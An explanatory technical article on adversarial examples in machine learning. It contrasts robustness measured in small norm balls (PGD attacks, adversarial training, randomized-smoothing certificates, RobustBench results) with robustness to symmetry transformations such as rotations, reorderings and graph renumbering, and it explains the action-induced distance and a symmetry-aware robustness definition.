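# Adversarial examples from symmetry transformations, and why robustness in a norm ball does not rule them out

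## Norm balls, symmetries and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model produces the wrong output, even though the alteration doesn't justify a different one. The best-known cases are photographs with faint noise added, which look unchanged to people but which the network classifies as a different object. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces such attacks to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. Research grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples".

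Most research since then has classified changes to an input by size, on the principle that a small enough change should not matter. In many tasks, some large changes should not matter either. A molecule turned upside down is still the same molecule. A list of the points on a scanned chair describes the same chair in any order, though reordering it may change the number at nearly every position in the file. Models can go wrong on these inputs too, but Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) wrote in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that little earlier work had studied small changes and these larger ones together.

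### The norm ball

A classifier is a function that takes an input, in practice a long list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

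To call two such lists close, one needs a distance. The field takes the difference between the altered input and the original, number by number, and measures its size with a norm. Three norms recur:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: square all the changes, add them up, take the square root.
- The l0 norm is the count of numbers that changed, however much each one moved. (Strictly this is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same, but everyone calls it one.)

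The norm ball around an input contains every input within a fixed distance of it. This distance is called the budget, or epsilon. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight, about 3% of its range. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the l-infinity budget is 4/255.

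These balls differ in shape as well as size. Changing all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 produces a change with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Changing only one number by 0.5 just fits the l2 ball but is about sixteen times the l-infinity budget. Robustness in one ball therefore does not establish robustness in the other.

Croce and colleagues explain that researchers keep the budgets small so that the true label should be the same everywhere in the ball. If it is, any prediction of a different label is an error, and nobody has to inspect the altered image to confirm that. The norm is only a proxy for what people can see. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the task of formalising adversarial examples ill-posed because perceptibility is subjective.

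### Attacks, adversarial training and certificates

Finding an adversarial example inside the ball is a search problem, and the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker needs access to the network and a loss function, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct class. The search starts at a random point in the ball. There the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Every value then moves one fixed step in its direction. If the result lies outside the ball, the attacker projects it back to the nearest point inside, which for the l-infinity norm means clipping each value to within epsilon of the original. Then the cycle repeats. In symbols, with x_t the current input, y the correct label, L the loss, α the step size and Π the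 projection:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and steps of size 2, with twenty steps in their hardest test. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that such searches might miss an isolated point with higher loss.

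Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues lower the average of the worst loss in each image's ball:

min over weights θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The trainer runs PGD against the current network (seven steps, on CIFAR-10), updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and then attacks the updated network again. This takes extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack, while the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Results have improved a good deal since. In April 2026 the public RobustBench leaderboard, which tests CIFAR-10 models against a fixed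 set of four attacks at 8/255, listed a normally trained network at 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The leading adversarially trained network scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack.

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a better attack may succeed. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly at every point of the ball, and attacks can only give an upper bound on it. A lower bound requires certificates, which are proofs, or guarantees that hold with a stated probability, that no perturbation in a given set changes the prediction. Formal verification can supply proofs, but NIST notes that it scales poorly and supports only some network operations. Large networks are usually certified with randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and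 returns the most frequently predicted class. If that class leads by a large enough margin, a small shift of the input cannot change the result. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) explains the intuition as finding the radius up to which the lowest possible share of the leading class still exceeds the highest possible share of the runner-up.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact radius in the l2 norm:

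R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the spread of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the leading class's share of the votes, p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 84% and 16%, the radius is about 0.5. At that radius, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet test images. The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the original network. It holds with high probability because the vote shares are estimated by sampling. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out that noise of equal strength in every direction can certify only an l2 ball.

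### Groups, orbits and equivariance

A symmetry transformation is a change of the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it in a known way. Group theory is the mathematics of these transformations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, where the bracketing of a chain of combinations doesn't affect the result, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses the example of rotating a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Two quarter turns make a half turn, and a quarter turn followed by a three-quarter turn returns the square to where it began.

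A group only defines how its members combine. To apply it to data, we need a group action, which is a rule by which each member g changes a particular kind of data x into g·x, so that applying h and then g has the same effect as applying their combination gh. The same group can act differently on different data. For example, a rotation may multiply an object's coordinates by a matrix but leave its label "chair" unchanged.

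The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into. Under quarter turns, the orbit of a photograph is normally four images. No member of an orbit is the original, unlike in a norm ball, where every other point is a corruption of the clean input at the centre. Every transformation in the group has an inverse, so any member of an orbit can be turned into any other.

A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so that transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly. Schuchardt and colleagues treat three tasks that illustrate this.

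In the first example, a classifier must name an object from a point cloud, such as a laser scanner produces. A point cloud is a table with one row of three coordinates per point. The order of the rows carries no information, so the correct label is invariant under reordering. An orbit, the set of all reorderings of one table, contains 3,628,800 tables for ten distinct points and more than 10^2500 for a thousand.

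In a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, the numbering of the nodes is just as arbitrary. Computers often store a graph as a square table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. Suppose three nodes form a chain, 1–2–3. Swapping the names of nodes 1 and 2 turns this into 2–1–3 and changes four of the table's nine entries, though the chain is the same. The answer is invariant if the task is to label the whole graph, but equivariant if the task is to label each node, because each label must stay with its node when the numbering changes.

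The third task is to predict the force on each atom of a molecule. When the molecule rotates, the true force vectors rotate with it. A model whose predicted vectors stayed fixed would be incorrect, so the usual idea that a robust prediction is a constant one is wrong for this task.

### Symmetries of the task and of the model

Task symmetry is the set of transformations that the correct answer respects, and model symmetry is the set that the model's predictions respect. Schuchardt and colleagues treat the task as an unknown function with certain equivariances, and the model as a learned approximation that need not share them.

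Designers sometimes build the symmetry into the model. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of convolutional layers, which are equivariant to shifts, meaning that shifting the image shifts the layer's output by the same amount. Older fully connected networks lack this property, which was one reason they failed at pattern recognition in the 1970s. When the symmetry isn't built in, the model has to learn it from transformed training examples and may learn it only partly. Modas warns that training on random rotations of up to 10 degrees may not make a classifier robust to larger ones.

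A model with too little symmetry for its task gives different answers to inputs that should get the same one. A model can also have too much symmetry and fail to distinguish inputs whose correct answers differ, which researchers call excessive invariance. For example, a digit classifier that is invariant to all rotations cannot tell a 6 from a 9. The right amount of symmetry depends on the task. *Geometric Deep Learning* notes that a tissue sample may lie either way up under the microscope, so its mirror image is equivalent, while a mirrored road sign may mean something else.

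Symmetries also differ in how exactly they can be applied to stored data. Reordering points, renumbering nodes and rotating a square image by 90 degrees are exact, because they only move the stored numbers to new places. Rotating an image by 30 degrees is inexact, because the rotated grid does not line up with the old one. Software has to interpolate new pixel values from their neighbours, and the corners of the image fall outside the frame. Rotating the image back does not restore it, so the inverse that the definition of a group requires exists only approximately. Schuchardt and colleagues note that interpolation can break an equivariance that a model has in theory. When a classifier fails on such an image, the cause could be either the rotation or the resampling.

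### Random tests and worst-case tests

There are two ways to look for failures among the inputs in a ball or an orbit. A random test draws perturbations without using the model's responses and reports how often the model is wrong. Croce and colleagues run a test of this kind alongside their attacks, averaging accuracy over common image corruptions. A worst-case test, such as PGD, uses the model's responses to search for the most harmful perturbation. The two tests can give very different results. If one perturbation in a million flips a prediction, a thousand random draws will miss it 99.9% of the time, while a search that follows the gradient may find it in a few steps.

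For symmetries, a tester can likewise either rotate each image by a random angle or mount a symmetry attack, which searches the transformations for one that makes the model's prediction inconsistent. The resulting input is a symmetry-generated adversarial example. If the only transformations are four quarter turns, the tester can try them all, and the search is complete. Trying all 10^2500 orderings of a point cloud is impossible, so a failed search is again weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

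A model that passes one of these tests inside a norm ball may still fail on symmetry-transformed inputs, which can lie far outside the ball. In their work on molecular forces, Schuchardt and colleagues considered perturbations of up to 2 femtometres. A half turn of the molecule moves an atom that sits one ångström from the axis by two ångströms, a hundred thousand times as far. A random test samples displacements within the ball and a worst-case test searches them thoroughly, but neither runs the model on the rotated molecule. Drawing a conclusion about that input from the test result also requires knowledge of the model's own symmetry.

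## The case for measuring robustness in a norm ball

Researchers who test models in norm balls know that the test leaves many inputs out. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as "necessary but not sufficient", since a model that has it may still fail on inputs outside the ball. The argument for the narrow test is that whether a model is robust within a given ball has a definite answer, which researchers can estimate with attacks, sometimes prove, and compare between models.

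### Why a small ball

Much early work on defences showed only that a new method stopped some known attacks, and later attacks often broke it. Mądry and colleagues proposed starting from a guarantee against every attack within a stated set of changes. If a model's worst loss over that set is low, it resists all of these attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defended this approach on scientific grounds, arguing that a claim of robustness has to be falsifiable. Without a stated set of allowed changes, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker could replace the picture with a different one.

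The set also has to be small enough that every image in it can keep the original label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts this automatic labelling as an advantage, although it mostly criticises the norm ball. The original label may no longer apply when the budget is large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image a uniform grey, and the classifier is not at fault for getting that image wrong.

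Finding the exact worst point in the ball is not feasible for large networks. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. But gradient search seems to come close. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD kept 46.8% accuracy against an attack with a different loss function, about the same as its 45.8% against PGD. Their guarantee assumes an opponent who relies on gradients, which they compared to the assumption in cryptography that an opponent has limited computing power.

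A model can look robust only because the attack failed, for example because the step size was wrong or the network's gradients carried no useful information. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth only queries the model, without using gradients. AutoAttack lowered nearly all the published accuracies that its developers rechecked. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, reports overestimates of more than ten percentage points among these 50 or so defences. RobustBench also excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because no standard attack evaluates them reliably.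 This makes the scores more trustworthy but leaves some kinds of defence off the leaderboard.

Certificates don't depend on the quality of any attack, and Cohen and colleagues presented theirs as a way to end the cycle of new defenses and new attacks that break them. They also proved that vote shares alone cannot certify any change beyond the l2 radius, because for each such change some classifier with the same shares would switch its answer. But the certified balls are small. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 49% at a radius of 0.5 to 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change a thousand pixels by 8 each on the 0-to-255 scale, or a single pixel by 255.

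### Scores in 2026

RobustBench tests every model on a leaderboard with the same images, budget and attacks, so the scores are comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each combination of data and budget. CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but a hundred classes.

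| Data | Norm and budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |

The 75.28% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 73.71% of the network that led the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. This may be because Bunzel counts only AutoAttack results, while RobustBench also records a lower figure when another attack reduces accuracy further.

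These are large gains over the 45.8% of 2017. But AutoAttack still makes the leading l-infinity models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet misclassify about a fifth of the images they otherwise get right, so even at these small budgets the best models are far from meeting the necessary condition. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, although *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still called RobustBench the reference benchmark in September 2026.

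To measure how much accuracy robust models lose on clean images, Bunzel compared nearly every one with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 3.5 points less accurate for CIFAR-10 in the l2 norm, 8.5 points for ImageNet and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100.

### Adding other perturbations

Rotations, blur and colour shifts mostly take an image outside the ball, but a tester can include them within the same approach. The tester defines a second set of inputs made by harmless changes, such as all rotations of the image by up to 30 degrees, and measures robustness to the union of this set and the ball. A model then counts as correct on an image only if it is correct on every input in both sets.

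In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, an early study of this kind, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 models against two sets of perturbations. The first was l-infinity noise with a budget of 4/255, half the usual size. The second combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. During training, they attacked each image in both ways and kept whichever version gave the higher loss. They tested on 1,000 images, using PGD with many restarts for the noise and trying all the small rotations and shifts.

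A network that had trained on noise alone classified 71.0% of the images correctly under noise, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between noise and rotation. A network that had trained on rotations and shifts alone scored 0.0% against the same choice. Training on both raised the score to 65.7%. That is a big improvement, though still five points short of the 71.0% that would have been possible if resisting rotations had cost nothing. (Tramèr and Boneh also proved, for a simple statistical model, that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable.)

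They then let the attacker mix the two, for example by using half of each budget to combine a smaller rotation with fainter noise. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. A union of two sets does not contain their mixtures, so a tester who wants to cover mixtures has to add them. The computation needed for this training also grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, later extended the list to 24 transformations of ImageNet photographs, including rotation, blur, brightness, snow and fog. Gradient search worked poorly because the loss rises and falls irregularly as a parameter such as the angle changes. They instead tried 50 random settings of each transformation on each image and measured accuracy on the most harmful one. Their defence applied one randomly chosen transformation to each image at every training step, which took little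 compute because it needed no search. Mean accuracy over the 24 attacks rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. But 50.0% is an average over separate attacks, and an attacker who could pick the worst of the 24 for each image would push accuracy lower.

Their results also show that little robustness carries over to transformations left out of training. ImageNet networks trained on a single transformation gained 6 to 20 points against others of the same family, such as other kinds of blur, but lost a quarter of a point on average against different families. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained only on the physical transformations had 0% accuracy against l-infinity noise of 2/255. When Sehwag and colleagues added noise to the training, accuracy against it rose to 64%, but accuracy against the other attacks fell by one to five points.

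The union approach thus works reasonably well for the changes someone has thought to include. *Auto-ART* describes more recent work on "continual adaptive robustness", in which researchers assume that the list will never be complete and require defences to adapt as new types of attack appear.

### What limits a real attacker

Gilmer and colleagues asked who would attack a classifier with a tiny perturbation, and what would prevent that person from using an easier attack. They sorted attackers by the constraints they face. Some might need a change that people cannot detect. Others only have to preserve the input's content, avoid looking suspicious, or deliver a payload, and some can submit any input.

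Gilmer and colleagues found plausible cases for every kind of attacker except one who needs an undetectable change, which is the case closest to the norm ball. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. Spammers compose their images from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face lock. The most popular example in the defence literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars, but Gilmer and colleagues replied that a vandal could knock the sign over instead.

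They consider the norm a poor measure of what people see, even when an attacker does need to stay unnoticed. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in every norm.

Gilmer and colleagues supported this with an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They attacked a network trained by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had yet broken within its l-infinity budget of 0.3. When they changed only the background around each digit, by any amount, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This needed no knowledge of the network and typically found an error within six tries.

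They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Any defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a separate passage, arguing that the right trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness depends on how often attackers will turn up, and that assuming they never will is usually too optimistic. In an example the paper reproduces, one defended model is worth using only if norm-bounded attacks make up at least 7.1% of the inputs.

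The same calculation applies to Bunzel's figures. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier scores 91.0% on clean images. If it fails on every attacked image, the most robust model in the table becomes the better choice once more than about 16% of inputs are attacked. On CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%, the threshold is about 7% at the l-infinity budget. Few deployed systems are likely to face norm-bounded attacks that often, so the case for robust models is weak on accuracy alone. It is stronger where an error under attack does far more harm than an ordinary error.

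Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, answered the following year. They conceded that the norm-bounded setting is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, but defended it as useful because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They also gave reasons to test the worst case even when there is no attacker. A deliberate search can expose faults too rare for random trials to reveal. People also cope with perturbations that reduce accurate networks to guessing, so the gap measures how far machine vision falls short of human vision. RobustBench adds that norm-bounded robustness has been useful in transfer learning and in making networks easier to interpret.

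Failure in the ball implies failure in practice when a real attacker can produce the inputs in the ball. Someone pirating a boxing match can, because faint noise leaves the match watchable. The implication is less certain when the attacker doesn't directly control the numbers that reach the model, as with a street sign that a camera photographs from changing angles. Carlini and colleagues themselves note that in malware detection, the attacker may not know which features the model uses.

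The two groups differ more on whether progress inside the ball leads to progress outside it. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced norm-bounded examples as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would generalise. Gilmer and colleagues think it hadn't, because the best methods simply optimised the metric. The 8.7% that Tramèr and Boneh measured a year later supports this view. The norm ball is still useful for exposing bad models, but a high score there is poor evidence of robustness to anything else.

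Gilmer and colleagues suggested testing models on whole families of content-preserving transformations that were held out of training. Such a test provides no worst-case guarantee, but it can include large symmetry transformations, which fall outside every norm ball small enough to preserve labels.

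## The case for counting symmetric inputs

Gilmer and colleagues criticised the norm ball by asking what real attackers do. Schuchardt and colleagues object to the norm-ball definition of robustness itself, and their objection doesn't depend on any particular attacker. In a task with symmetries, a prediction can count as robust under that definition even though it changes when the input takes another, equivalent form.

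### The gap

Suppose a model passes a robustness test by giving the same answer for every input within distance ε of x. Let x' be any input in that ball, and let g be a symmetry of the task. The correct answer for g·x' is then either the correct answer for x' or a known transformation of it. But g·x' may lie far outside the ball, where the test doesn't restrict the model's behaviour. If the model's answer at g·x' is inconsistent with its answer at x', someone can change its output without changing anything relevant to the task. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that such a prediction "can hardly be considered robust", although it passed the test.

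For example, suppose the input is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the correct label is 1 if either number exceeds 1.5, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the numbers never changes the correct label, so the swap is a symmetry of the task. The model uses only the first number and outputs 1 if a exceeds 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

The model correctly outputs 1 at (3, 0). To change this output, an attacker has to lower the first number from 3 to 1.5, so the prediction is constant at every distance below 1.5. At (0, 3) the model outputs 0, and an attacker has to raise the first number from 0 to above 1.5 to change it, so this prediction is constant within the same radius. Both predictions pass the norm-ball test by the same margin, yet they contradict each other because the two inputs differ only in the order of their numbers.

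A second model checks both numbers and is always right. The two models give the same answer everywhere in the ball of radius 1.5 around (3, 0), so no test inside the ball can tell them apart, whether it samples at random, follows gradients or proves that the prediction is constant. To find out which model they have, a tester has to query it outside the ball or know something about how it works.

Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, proved a similar result for language models. Many questions can be rewritten in equivalent ways, such as by renumbering the nodes of a graph, reordering the options of a multiple-choice question or renaming the variables in a program. A common way to improve a model's answer is to sample many responses to the same prompt and combine them. Tahmasebi and Weber construct two cases in which the responses to the original prompt are identical, but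 a different answer wins after averaging over all rewritings. A procedure that only queries the original prompt cannot distinguish the two cases, so if they are equally likely, it picks the wrong answer at least half the time, however many responses it draws. This worst-case construction does not show how much any actual model varies between rewritings, but it does show that repeatedly sampling one prompt cannot determine this.

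Even if we treat the model's answer at (0, 3) as an ordinary error on a clean input, as a defender of the norm ball might, an accuracy test will catch it only if (0, 3) is in the test set. Test sets usually contain one form of each object, and a point cloud of a thousand points has far too many orderings to include them all.

Unlike measuring accuracy, comparing symmetric forms doesn't require the tester to know the correct answer. The tester only needs to know how the symmetry should change the answer, if at all. If a model labels (3, 0) and (0, 3) differently, at least one label is wrong. Schuchardt and colleagues note that earlier researchers tried to include the true label in the definition of robustness. Because the true label of a perturbed input is usually unknown, those researchers could experiment only on simple artificial data or with human participants.

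### Why a larger ball is no cure

Enlarging the ball to include the symmetric forms doesn't solve the problem, because the larger ball can also include inputs with a different correct label. In the example, (0, 3) lies at a distance of 3√2, or about 4.24, from (3, 0). A ball of that radius around (3, 0) also contains (0, 0), at distance 3, where the correct label is 0, so a model that gave one answer throughout the ball would be wrong somewhere in it. The correct label is constant only up to a radius of 1.5. Switching to the l-infinity norm doesn't help, since (0, 3) and (0, 0) are then equally far from (3, 0).

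The same thing happens with images. Take a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background and shift it one pixel to the right. The ten pixels of its left column turn black, and the ten pixels just beyond its right edge turn white, so 20 pixels change by the full range from 0 to 1. The l2 distance is √20, or about 4.47. The l-infinity distance is 1, far above the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.03.

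An l-infinity ball with a radius of 1 contains every possible image, so no useful classifier could be constant in it. The l2 ball of radius 4.47 is smaller, but it still contains images of other shapes. Blackening two columns of the square also changes 20 pixels by the full range, so the resulting 10 by 8 rectangle is exactly as far from the original as the shifted square is. Larger shifts make the problem worse. Moving the square six pixels changes 120 pixels, while deleting it changes only 100, so a completely black image is closer to the original in the l2 norm than the shifted square is.

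*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that two images from different categories may also be very close together. As a norm ball around an image grows, it may therefore include an image from another category before it includes a symmetric copy of the original, and no choice of radius changes that order.

Every input belongs to exactly one orbit, so a model can be constant on each orbit and still distinguish one orbit from another. Norm balls overlap, and a model that is constant on two overlapping balls must give both the same answer. If it were constant in the ball around every possible input, even with a tiny ε, it would have to give the same answer to everything. We can therefore require invariance on every orbit, but constancy in a ball only around inputs that are not too close to a class boundary.

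In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) base their theory of robustness to rotations on dividing the images into separate sets, each containing rotated versions of one image. They point out that l-infinity noise does not in general assign each image to one set. For small rotations they have to assume that the sets do not overlap, because without some such assumption, several small rotations in a row would link an image to its large rotations.

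### Measuring distance after alignment

Schuchardt and colleagues keep the small budget and replace the distance. Let d be the original distance, such as the l2 norm of the difference, and let D be the new one. They require three things of it:

1. D(x, g·x') = D(x, x') for every symmetry g. All symmetric forms of x' are then equally far from x, and either all of them are inside the budget or none is.
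2. D(x, x') ≤ d(x, x'). Inputs that were close remain close, so the model still has to resist sensor noise and measurement error.
3. D is the largest function that meets the first two requirements. Otherwise D could be zero everywhere, and every input would count as a small perturbation of every other.

Exactly one function satisfies all three:

D(x, x') = min over g of d(x, g·x')

To compute what Schuchardt and colleagues call the action-induced distance, one aligns x' with x as closely as the symmetries allow, then measures the difference that remains.

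D(x, x') equals D(x, g·x') for any g by the first requirement, and D(x, g·x') is at most d(x, g·x') by the second. So D(x, x') is at most the minimum of d(x, g·x') over all g. This minimum meets the first requirement because x' and g·x' have the same orbit, and the minimum is taken over that whole orbit. It meets the second because the group includes the transformation that does nothing, for which d(x, g·x') is d(x, x'). No function that meets both requirements can be larger, so the minimum is the only one that also meets the third.

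In the two-number example, the group has only two members, the swap and the transformation that does nothing. The new distance from (3, 0) to (0, 3) is 0, and the distance to (0, 0) is still 3. A small budget now includes the equivalent input and excludes the different one. The input (0.4, 2.8) combines the swap with some noise. Its original distance from (3, 0) is 3.82, and its new distance is 0.45.

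Trying every alignment is often impossible, but some groups allow a shortcut. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) describes one for lists of numbers whose order doesn't matter. Sorting both lists from largest to smallest and taking the ordinary l2 distance gives exactly the action-induced distance. This doesn't work for point clouds, where each row holds three coordinates and sorting by one of them may mismatch the others.

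Mathematicians use this distance to measure how far apart two orbits are, and Schuchardt and colleagues claim only to have justified its use for robustness, not to have invented it. Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023), in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, argue that it is the more appropriate distance for data such as graphs, point clouds, landmarks on biological specimens, and audio recordings with different time delays. *Alexandrov geometry* (2019) characterises the distance on a space of orbits as the largest distance that never exceeds the original one, which closely matches the three requirements.

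The uniqueness proof applies to a given group and original distance, but it doesn't show how to choose them. If the original distance already ignores the symmetries, the construction leaves it unchanged. For reordered point clouds, one such distance is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point in either cloud and the nearest point in the other. Two researchers could therefore accept all three requirements, start from different distances and disagree about which clouds are close.

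### Two familiar instances

For graphs, the original distance counts the entries that differ between two tables of edges, and the symmetries renumber the nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that the action-induced distance is then the graph edit distance, the fewest edge insertions and deletions that turn one graph into a renumbered copy of the other.

In the earlier chain 1–2–3, swapping the names of nodes 1 and 2 changes four entries in the table. Adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 turns the chain into a triangle but changes only two entries, because the table records each edge twice. The original distance therefore puts the triangle closer to the chain than the renumbered copy is. The edit distance from the chain is 0 for the renumbered copy and one edge for the triangle.

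For point clouds, the original distance is the l2 norm over the whole table of coordinates, and the symmetries are reorderings of the points combined with rotations and shifts of the whole object. The action-induced distance is then what engineers call the registration distance, which is the distance left after matching the points of the two clouds and rigidly moving one cloud onto the other as closely as possible. Suppose one scan places the ends of a rod at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and another places them at (5, 1) and (5, 3.1). The original distance is 6.68. When the second rod is laid over the first with their centres together, each end is off by 0.05, so the registration distance is 0.07. This distance reflects the only real discrepancy between the scans, which is that the second rod measures 2.1 units instead of 2.

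### The set of allowed inputs

With the new distance, the set of inputs on which a prediction at x has to hold up is

{ x' : min over g of d(x, g·x') ≤ ε }

Schuchardt and colleagues show that this is the same as

{ g·x' : g in the group, d(x, x') ≤ ε }

This is because, for any member of the first set, some g brings it to within ε of x. Applying the inverse of g to the result recovers the member, which is therefore a small perturbation of x followed by a symmetry transformation, as the second form requires. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

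In the second form, an attacker perturbs x by at most ε and then applies any symmetry transformation to the result. If the symmetries preserve distances, the resulting set consists of a ball of radius ε around each member of the orbit. In the two-number example, this gives one disc around (3, 0) and another around (0, 3). For a cloud of distinct points that may be reordered, it gives one ball for each ordering.

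Tramèr and Boneh had to treat mixtures of noise and rotation separately, because the union of their two perturbation sets did not contain these mixtures. Here, every symmetry can be combined with the full noise budget, so mixtures are already included.

The enlarged set also keeps the main advantage of a small ball, which is that nobody has to relabel the perturbed inputs. If every input in the ball around x has the same correct label, and the task is invariant, then applying g to any of those inputs doesn't change its label. Every input in the enlarged set therefore has the same label as x, even those far from x. In the two-number example, this holds for any ε below 1.5, the same limit as for an ordinary ball.

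### Comparing the outputs

For an invariant task, the tester can check whether the two predictions agree. This check doesn't work for equivariant tasks, where the correct output should change along with the input. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of predicting a path from drone footage, where the path should turn as the drone turns. If the correct path in the original footage points in the direction (1, 0), it should point in the direction (0, 1) after a quarter turn of the footage. Comparing the two paths directly would give a difference of √2 and count even a perfect prediction as a failure.

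Schuchardt and colleagues undo the particular transformation that was applied to the input before they compare outputs. They compare f(x) with g⁻¹·f(g·x'), where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g. Taking the smallest difference over all rotations, as is done for the inputs, would give a perfect score to a model that turned its predicted path by an arbitrary angle, because any arrow of length 1 can be rotated onto any other. If the model predicts (0, 1) for the turned footage, undoing the quarter turn gives (1, 0), and the difference is 0. If it still predicts (1, 0), undoing the turn gives (0, −1), and the difference is √2, so the model that kept its output constant now fails.

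Tahmasebi and Weber likewise undo the transformation on the answers before combining them. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change the letter of the correct one, so a model that always answers "B" is not consistent.

The order of operations matters if the tester needs only part of the output. Suppose a model labels every node of a graph and the tester cares about node 5. The tester has to undo the renumbering before reading the label of node 5. Otherwise, the label might belong to a different node that was renumbered as 5.

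### The full definition

Let d_out measure the difference between two outputs. A prediction f(x) is robust in the sense of Schuchardt and colleagues if

max over g and over x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε of d_out( f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x') ) ≤ δ

ε limits the perturbation before the symmetry transformation, and δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. For a classifier, d_out is usually 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they don't, and δ is 0. For molecular forces, d_out can be the average error per atom, and δ can be a physical tolerance.

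The model that checks only the first number fails this definition at (3, 0) for every ε, including 0, because the swap alone changes its answer. The model that checks both numbers passes for every ε below 1.5.

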